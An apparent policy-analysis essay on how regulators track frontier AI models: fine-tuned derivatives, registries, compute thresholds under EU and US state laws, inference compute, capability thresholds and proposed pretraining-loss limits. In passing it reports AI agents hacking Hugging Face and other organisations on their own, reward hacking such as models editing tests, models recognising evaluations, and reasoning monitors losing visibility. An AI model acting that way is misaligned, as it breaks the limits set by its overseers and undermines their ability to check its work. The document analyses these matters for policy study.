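Governments could regulate these developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This targets the people who make the changes, but there are a great many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. Rules that a large company can handle may also force small ones out of the market. Regulators could instead require the original developer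 to guard against harmful modification, perhaps by limiting which changes customers can make. Far fewer companies would be involved, and they have more resources, but they cannot foresee every modification and may respond by forbidding useful ones. If their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no direct way to intervene. The lightest option is to clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance, which keeps the rules narrow but may not be enough.

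Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, binding requirements on original developers, and readiness to regulate downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That ordering is sensible for models a company keeps on its own servers, since the company can monitor fine-tuning and refuse it. It works much less well for open-weight models, because the original developer loses control of them at release. For those models, either the requirements on original developers would have to take effect before release, or regulators would have to rely mostly on targeted rules for downstream developers.

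California's vetoed SB 1047 had a secondary threshold for further development of a model that was already covered, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). The original model's legal status therefore affected how the bill treated models derived from it. This approach suits cases where modest extra training greatly changes a very capable model.

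### Regulating families of models

Casper and colleagues also suggest, without working out the details, that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Two models that differ by a little fine-tuning will often behave alike, so putting both through the same requirements may be wasteful.

The obvious definition of a family is every model that descends from one pre-training run. The Commission already does something close to this, but only within one company. Applying the definition across companies could avoid a lot of repeated testing. If a set of safety tests costs €200,000 and a base model has 40 variants, testing the family once instead of testing each variant saves €7.8 million.

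Testing one model per family saves work only if the result is informative about the family's most dangerous variant. Results from a carefully trained chatbot would reveal little about a variant whose owner has removed its refusals. An evaluator should therefore try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the base model before testing it, and record the result as the family's. Defining families by shared weights still creates awkward cases. A merged model can belong to two families, and a student model made by distillation falls outside its teacher's family because they share no weights, even though it has many of the teacher's abilities.

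### Registries, proposed and actual

A model registry is a list, usually held by a government, of models and the companies responsible for them. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed one in 2023 in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Developers of large models would confidentially disclose details about them to a national office. Without such a list, a government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a type of model has to learn from the press which companies to contact.

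*AI Model Registries* (2024), by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and colleagues, develops the idea further. The proposed registry would record a frontier model's architecture, size, training compute and training data, and the paper examines which safety test results would be worth adding. Enforcement would rely mainly on allowing customers to use only registered models, with fines as a backup. This is clever because even a foreign developer that might ignore a fine would notice losing its customers. But it depends on the rule for what counts as the same model. If fine-tuned copies inherit their parent's registration, a copy with its safeguards removed would be allowed, but if they don't, every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with an adapter would have to register it.

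The Fable 5 case suggests adding fields to a simple list of models. Each entry should name the parent models, the products built on the model, and the date of each change to either. If the weights are published, the entry should also include a hash of the weights.

In the EU, providers of the most capable models must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that a model will reach it, which can be before training ends. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send these notifications through a secure online platform, along with reports of serious incidents and, under a voluntary code of practice, safety reports on each model. The Commission has been able to enforce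 these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Providers of less capable general-purpose models do not have to notify anyone, but they must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request.

China's broader system tracks both models and applications. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion before releasing them to the public, and it reported 302 filings by the end of 2024. Products that only call a model already on file go through a lighter local procedure, and 105 did so that year. In the United States, the federal reporting duty ended when President Biden's order was revoked.

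### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A model that stays on its developer's servers is a good unit by most of the four tests. Observers can agree on what it is if the developer keeps honest records. It is visible very early, and somebody can act on it. For example, when the export order arrived in June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. The model is a weaker unit for following harm, since the same weights can be behind a product that refuses to help with an attack and one that helps.

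Open-weight models are worse units for tracking hazards on nearly every test. Suppose a developer publishes a model, 500 people publish fine-tuned versions of it, and others make four copies of each version, with the weights rounded to produce different file sizes. There are now 2,500 derived files, and observers could reasonably count one model, 501 or 2,501. Only the original was visible before release. Its developer can correct the next version but not the copies already in circulation.

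These developers also have fewer legal duties under the AI Act. The provider of a free and open-source model without systemic risk does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write any for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The reasoning is that openness already supplies much of the information. That is fair for the original model, whose weights and architecture anyone can inspect, but openness reveals less about the 500 fine-tuned versions, whose makers may publish only a file and a one-line description.

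In the Commission's guidelines, the provider of an uploaded model is the company that developed it, not the site that hosts it. A regulator might still turn to the hosting site, which could compare new uploads with the hash of a file that an authority had told it to remove. Changing a single weight would be enough to evade this check, because it would change the file's hash.

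## Training compute as a proxy for dangerous models

Developers and hobbyists publish far more models than any regulator could examine, so a law that tracks models needs an easy way to pick out the few that deserve attention. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have chosen training compute for this purpose.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer can work out training compute from the plan for a training run, so it can know months ahead whether a law will apply. Suppose the plan calls for 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs

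20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

or about 6.9 × 10²³ a day. It reaches 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and passes 10²⁶ after about 145.

Compute also costs money, so a threshold exempts small firms without a separate rule about size. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the cluster costs $960,000 a day, and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million.

Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in research at OpenAI that a language model's prediction error follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Kaplan and McCandlish later helped to found Anthropic, and in December 2026 both argued that the compute in a training run had become a poor guide to what a model can do.

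### Four thresholds and their consequences

The table shows the main thresholds, along with the time and rent that the cluster in the example would need to reach each one.

| Threshold | Law | What crossing it triggers | Time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 3.5 hours | $139,000 |
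| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk: notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | 14.5 days | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | A transparency report for each released model and reports of critical safety incidents; for large companies, a published safety framework | 145 days | $139 million |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | 145 days | $139 million |

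The 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, which use it as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. A model that can only play chess would not count, however much compute was used to train it.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular safety standard and only required developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The National Law Review reports that the law defines such a risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The safety framework is required only for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

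The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models. Another, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers, which can see a large training run on their own machines.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

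The AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them.

The provider can try to rebut that presumption when it notifies the Commission, by submitting evidence that its model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a company might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new design that turns out worse than models anyone can download. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the stricter duties apply.

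The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the evidence to consider, including the number of weights, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only once at least six months have passed since the designation.

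The threshold mostly decides who has to prove their case. The provider must show that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is harmless, while the Commission must show that a model below the threshold belongs with the most advanced. A small office with many models to watch will probably do this for only a few.

SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capabilities. The law has no process for a developer to rebut that classification or for officials to designate a model below the threshold. This makes the rule predictable, but California's officials cannot correct a mistake in a single case and can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

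### What goes into the total

The 90 days in the example cover only pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Many also use a model to generate synthetic data for training, and most occasionally abandon a run. Suppose the developer also spends 30 days of the cluster's time on reinforcement learning, 30 on synthetic data and 20 on an earlier run that it abandoned.

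| Activity | Days | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 90 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing synthetic data | 30 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| Abandoned run | 20 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.18 × 10²⁶ |

The developer is far above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on any of these totals. Whether it exceeds California's threshold depends on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. The statutory definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Those add up to 8.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The definition does not mention synthetic data, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether generating it is part of the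 original run. The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Neither text mentions abandoned runs. Leaving them out is fair if nothing from the run survives in the released model. But developers save copies of a model during training and often restart from one. If a fault appeared on day 15 of a 20-day run and the developer resumed from that day's copy, the compute from the first 15 days contributed to the final model and should count, while the compute from the last five should not.

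Estimating operations from the number of training days can also give the wrong total. During reinforcement learning, a model generates text one token at a time, which often leaves chips idle for longer than pre-training does. If the cluster averaged 10% of its top speed during this stage, those 30 days would add about 5 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2.1 × 10²⁵. A developer can avoid this error by multiplying the number of tokens processed by the operations per token, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot.

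An inspector who guessed the wrong arithmetic precision could also be out by a factor of two or more, because SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision and chips run faster at lower precision. They are usually about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the example's speed was for 16-bit numbers, switching to 8-bit at that ratio would take the cluster past 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days instead of 145. On Nvidia's new Rubin chips the factor is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov's comment on a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

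Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer could spend 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a teacher model, use it only internally, and release a student that took 10²⁵ to train. SB 53 covers the teacher, but the student is a new model with its own training run, so it seems to fall outside the law's definition even if it has most of the teacher's abilities.

### How the proxy has held up

When EU legislators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in 2023, very few models had reached it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation, but every change makes it harder for developers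 to plan.

The American law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the same trouble in California, where more developers could come within scope as computing technology improved and investment continued. Anthropic said in early 2025 that its Sonnet 3.7 model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but that future models would be much bigger, according to the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

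On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, Mythos 5 and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded 10²⁶.

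Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on the same day. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a great deal of it, but much of that compute would not count towards any single model's total. His own post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as an alternative to training compute.

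Whether these developments call for a higher or lower threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If developers need only 1/*g* as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a threshold that starts at *T* should be *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ should fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

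If the aim is to catch only the leading models of the day, the compute threshold should follow the amount leading developers use, which most people expected to rise. Both the EU and California have chosen this aim. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and California's annual review must keep the definition on models "at the frontier". It would have been a mistake to raise the EU threshold, perhaps to 10²⁶, as the obvious response to tens of models exceeding 10²⁵. McCandlish's disclosure shows that this would have removed most of the year's Claude models from the presumption, so the Commission's hesitation looks better now than it did in April.

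McCandlish wants California to lower its compute threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. The lower threshold would match the EU's, which supports the change because SB 53 requires the state to consider thresholds in international standards. At 10²⁵, the compute test would exclude far fewer companies, but the revenue condition would still protect small ones. McCandlish also argues that regulators should look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

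The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Its instructions favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is hard to verify, because laboratories usually keep their figures secret for commercial reasons. Nesov had estimated from prices and chip performance that Anthropic's first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips involved, from about 50,000 to about 25,000. If a careful outsider can be that far off, the state will have to inspect records or rely on what companies tell it.

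### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose site hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The company published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Anthropic then admitted to similar break-ins by models it was testing, according to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own* (2026).

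McCandlish cites the Hugging Face case as evidence against the current threshold, arguing that relying on 10²⁶ operations alone left the event outside the rules. SB 53 ties its incident reports to frontier models, so a company can be a frontier developer because of one large model and have no duty to report what a smaller one does. The public cannot check how much compute OpenAI used to train its models in the case, so it is hard to say how far the threshold would have to fall to include them.

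Lowering the threshold would probably not be enough. The EU already uses 10²⁵ FLOP, yet LawAI's legal analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. LawAI suggests this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents must be reported. A model can be above the threshold while an incident involving it falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

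### Defending the threshold as a first filter

A compute threshold can be a useful filter even if compute doesn't measure danger. It only has to select which models to test, and the tests can measure the danger. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and testing one costs €200,000. Testing them all would cost €200 million. If a threshold selects 40 models, eight of them dangerous, testing costs €8 million and misses two dangerous models. That may be a good trade-off if the duties are light and officials have another way to find the missing two, as the EU does with its power to designate models below the threshold. The trade-off is worse in California, where officials cannot add models below the threshold.

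The filter also gets worse without anybody noticing. If better methods bring three more of the ten dangerous models below the threshold, five will go untested instead of two, while testing costs and the number of reports officials receive will stay much the same. Only testing a sample of models below the threshold would reveal this. Legislators could fund that by setting aside a small part of the testing budget for exempt models.

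Nesov gives a reason to keep counting compute even now. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the methods developed in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Both starting numbers are guesses, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values, because better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs without removing the need for it. The threshold should therefore change as methods improve, and whoever sets it needs up-to-date figures from developers.

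Critics reply that the methods spread. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips, because they assume that unmonitored clusters are too small to produce anything dangerous. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, a government could hide a project more easily, and an agreement could not last as long. This objection is more serious for a treaty than for a domestic law. A company that sells a model in California has to release it publicly, so officials can at least test it, which they can't do with a secret project.

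A compute threshold also misses small models that are dangerous in one narrow way. A threshold low enough to cover the speech model in the hypothetical fraud would also cover thousands of harmless models. Compute thresholds can serve as a filter for risks that come with general ability, such as skill at hacking, but they are close to useless for fraud or discrimination.

California's advisers have suggested relying less on the threshold. In November 2026, an official report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature agrees, a small developer could no longer avoid every duty by staying under 10²⁶. The state would still have to decide which companies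 to inspect first, and compute would be one sensible way to choose.

### Compute spent when models run

How well a model performs depends only partly on its training. Running a trained model (inference) also takes compute, and using more of it can improve the results. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best.

Attempts are especially valuable when success is easy to check. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of finding a working way into a particular server each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

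1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Repeated attempts add little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and each attempt takes 10 million tokens, an attempt uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Two hundred attempts use 4 × 10²⁰, which is 1/250,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands the server will often misunderstand it the same way each time. Repetition also does not help with a task the model cannot do at all.

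Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. When the 20,000 chips in the example finish training the model, the developer can use them to run it. At 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, they could in theory produce 40 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies each writing 40 tokens a second. Memory limits would make the real number lower. A law based on training compute would treat the model the same whether its owner ran ten copies or several hundred thousand.

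Developers can also move spending from training to inference. A company that wants to stay below 10²⁶ could train a slightly weaker model and give it longer to reason about each question. Its customers might not notice a difference in quality, though the price might differ.

Legislators could add a limit on inference compute, but it would be harder to apply than a limit on training compute. The developer cannot know the total before release, and a single user can raise it at any time. The deployer often runs the inference, and if the model is open-weight, the developer may never learn who the deployer is. Cloud providers are better placed to notice unusual use, but they see how busy their machines are and usually not what the machines are doing. To them, checking a year of a bank's transactions for fraud could look much like searching the bank's software for weaknesses to attack.

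A rule about inference compute would have to track customer accounts or deployed systems, because a model's entry in a register stays the same however much compute its users spend. Before release, developers can still help by testing the model with a large inference budget, perhaps 200 attempts at each task instead of one, and publishing how quickly the results improve. Officials could then at least tell whether a modest score came from a weak model or from too few attempts.

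## Tracking by capability: thresholds for what a model can do

Regulators are interested in training compute because it tends to rise with ability. A tracking scheme can also record ability directly. For example, an entry might state that a certain model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a web browser, given the source code and $2,000 worth of computing. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law requires extra precautions, regardless of what the model cost to train.

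Most of these thresholds are in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage the worst risks from their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a developer specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests its models for them.

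### How a safety framework uses a threshold

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template from a non-profit that tests AI models. It is a good guide to the steps because it shows which parts a company has to fill in itself.

The company begins by naming the abilities. The template lists three: helping people make or use chemical or biological weapons, advanced hacking, and automating AI research. A useful name also specifies who is being helped. Enabling someone with no technical background to make a weapon is a different ability from helping an expert make a more harmful one, and a model could have either without the other.

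Next, the company chooses tests, starting with ones that are easy to run. One example in the template is a multiple-choice exam on laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The company sets its alarm level well below the experts' score. A model that scores below that level probably lacks the dangerous ability, while a model that scores above it needs a more demanding test. For biological weapons, evaluators can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without. If six of 60 novices succeed alone and 18 of 60 succeed with the model, the model has tripled the success rate.

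Someone then has to decide whether tripling is too much. METR's template leaves that threshold blank, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also leaves it to the companies. Its signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, which makes the company plan for that tier in advance. But because each company defines its own tiers, the Commission can't assume that two companies' models are equally good at hacking when both are reported in the second tier for cyber offence.

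When the company tests the model, it tries to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. METR suggests finding tasks that anyone with that ability could do, and showing that the model fails them even after a determined effort to make it succeed. That effort should match what a malicious person with the model's weights might try, including fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, connecting it to tools and running several copies as a team.

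A model that might have the ability triggers two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the weights from theft and must be in place before the company develops a model that reaches the threshold. Deployment measures, such as refusals and filters, must be in place before people can use the model. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it halts further frontier development. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last model it tested.

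### One model, two scores

Results depend heavily on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules a player has to work out by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, the first model to do so. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%.

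If a framework had set its threshold at 80%, the same weights would have crossed it in one run but not the other. Both scores are correct. The standard setup is better for comparing models because every developer faces the same conditions, but the adapted score is more useful for a danger threshold because a determined attacker will also adapt the setup.

Each entry in a capability register should therefore record the tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing budget, as well as the model's name and score. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a rise from 70% to 100% came from a better model or from better software around the old one. Anyone with access to the model can write such software, even long after release.

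Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public configuration. A three-point gap is too small to rank the two models when the setups differ that much.

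A failed test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than it may seem. Suppose a model tries to break into a test server 50 times and fails every time. Its true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 5.8%, because a model with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about once in 20 experiments (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker using that model would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. To rule out success by an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would have to make roughly as many, or find an easier task that the model also can't do.

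### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them.

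"Hacking ability" therefore covers at least two units. Discovery means reading a program and noticing a flaw, such as a very long file name overwriting part of the computer's memory. Exploitation means using the flaw to take control of the machine, and it is easier to score because the attack either works or fails. To score discovery, a tester has to know how many flaws the program contains, which nobody does for real software, and also count false alarms. A model that reports 1,000 suspected flaws, 50 of them real, may be less useful than one that reports 40 real flaws and nothing else. The older discovery test in METR's template penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% on it.

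A threshold's wording determines how such a mixed result counts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "high" level for cybersecurity that a model can reach by automating the discovery *and* exploitation of useful flaws. A model that exploits any flaw it is given but is no better at finding them would be a borderline case. The two abilities also call for different responses. Better discovery helps defenders at least as much as attackers, since a company can search its own code first. Better exploitation mostly shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks, so software companies need to distribute fixes faster. Epoch's finding supports giving each ability its own entry.

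### Pretraining loss as a limit

Testing abilities one at a time is slow, and a new model may have abilities that nobody has a test for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed supplementing these tests with a single number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's loss figures and suggested that developers use the measure to agree on limits.

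During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. For each token it spreads its bets over the possibilities, and the loss depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, as if they were choosing at random between two or four tokens. Developers measure loss on text the model did not see in training. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability because, for example, a model has to capture something about what a program does to predict its next line well.

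OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

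Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know which ones. He proposes that developers commit to stopping at an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

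That level may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to Pachocki's range between February and March 2027. At the older rate, this would have taken 17 to 28 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

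Loss has two advantages over capability tests as a trigger. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin, and it can still show improvement after models score 100% on a test. Its main weakness is that nobody can yet translate it into particular abilities, so an official cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can design a virus.

Lower loss does not even guarantee more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that comparing models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one. Suppose two models each predict ten words. The first gives the right word a probability of 45% every time but gives some wrong word 50%, so its best guess is never right, and its loss is 0.80. The second gives the right word 90% eight times and 0.1% twice. Its best guess is right eight times out of ten, but its two confident mistakes raise its loss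 to 1.47. Differences this large are unlikely over a large body of text, but small differences in loss deserve some caution.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and praised Pachocki's openness. He also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not measure what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. The scores below illustrate this for OpenAI's models. They come from Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported by 机器之心.

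| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have identical losses of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Trends also support Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until early 2026, so an official who watched only loss would have noticed the acceleration almost two years late.

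Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how training winds down at the end or adding goals besides predicting the next token. Customers pay for ability rather than low loss, so a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example, in which a developer could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. If the model gives every Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. A milder version would be enough to get around a limit. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of *e*⁻⁵⁰, its average loss rises by 0.1, so a model that should measure 0.66 measures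 0.76, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training goal was a trick.

Honest companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and a limit of 0.69 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this part of the problem. An outside body would still need to test every company's models on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could arrange this fairly easily.

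Kaplan's third objection is that if developers can't improve pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. A flawed training exercise can reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, a model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to edit the tests. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

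Kaplan also cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence for a general rule. All four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its lower score.

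Some evidence also supports Pachocki. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. He replies that the monitors will improve along with the models. He may be right, but no one has shown that they will improve fast enough. The published evidence does not settle the dispute over which kind of training makes a model harder to supervise.

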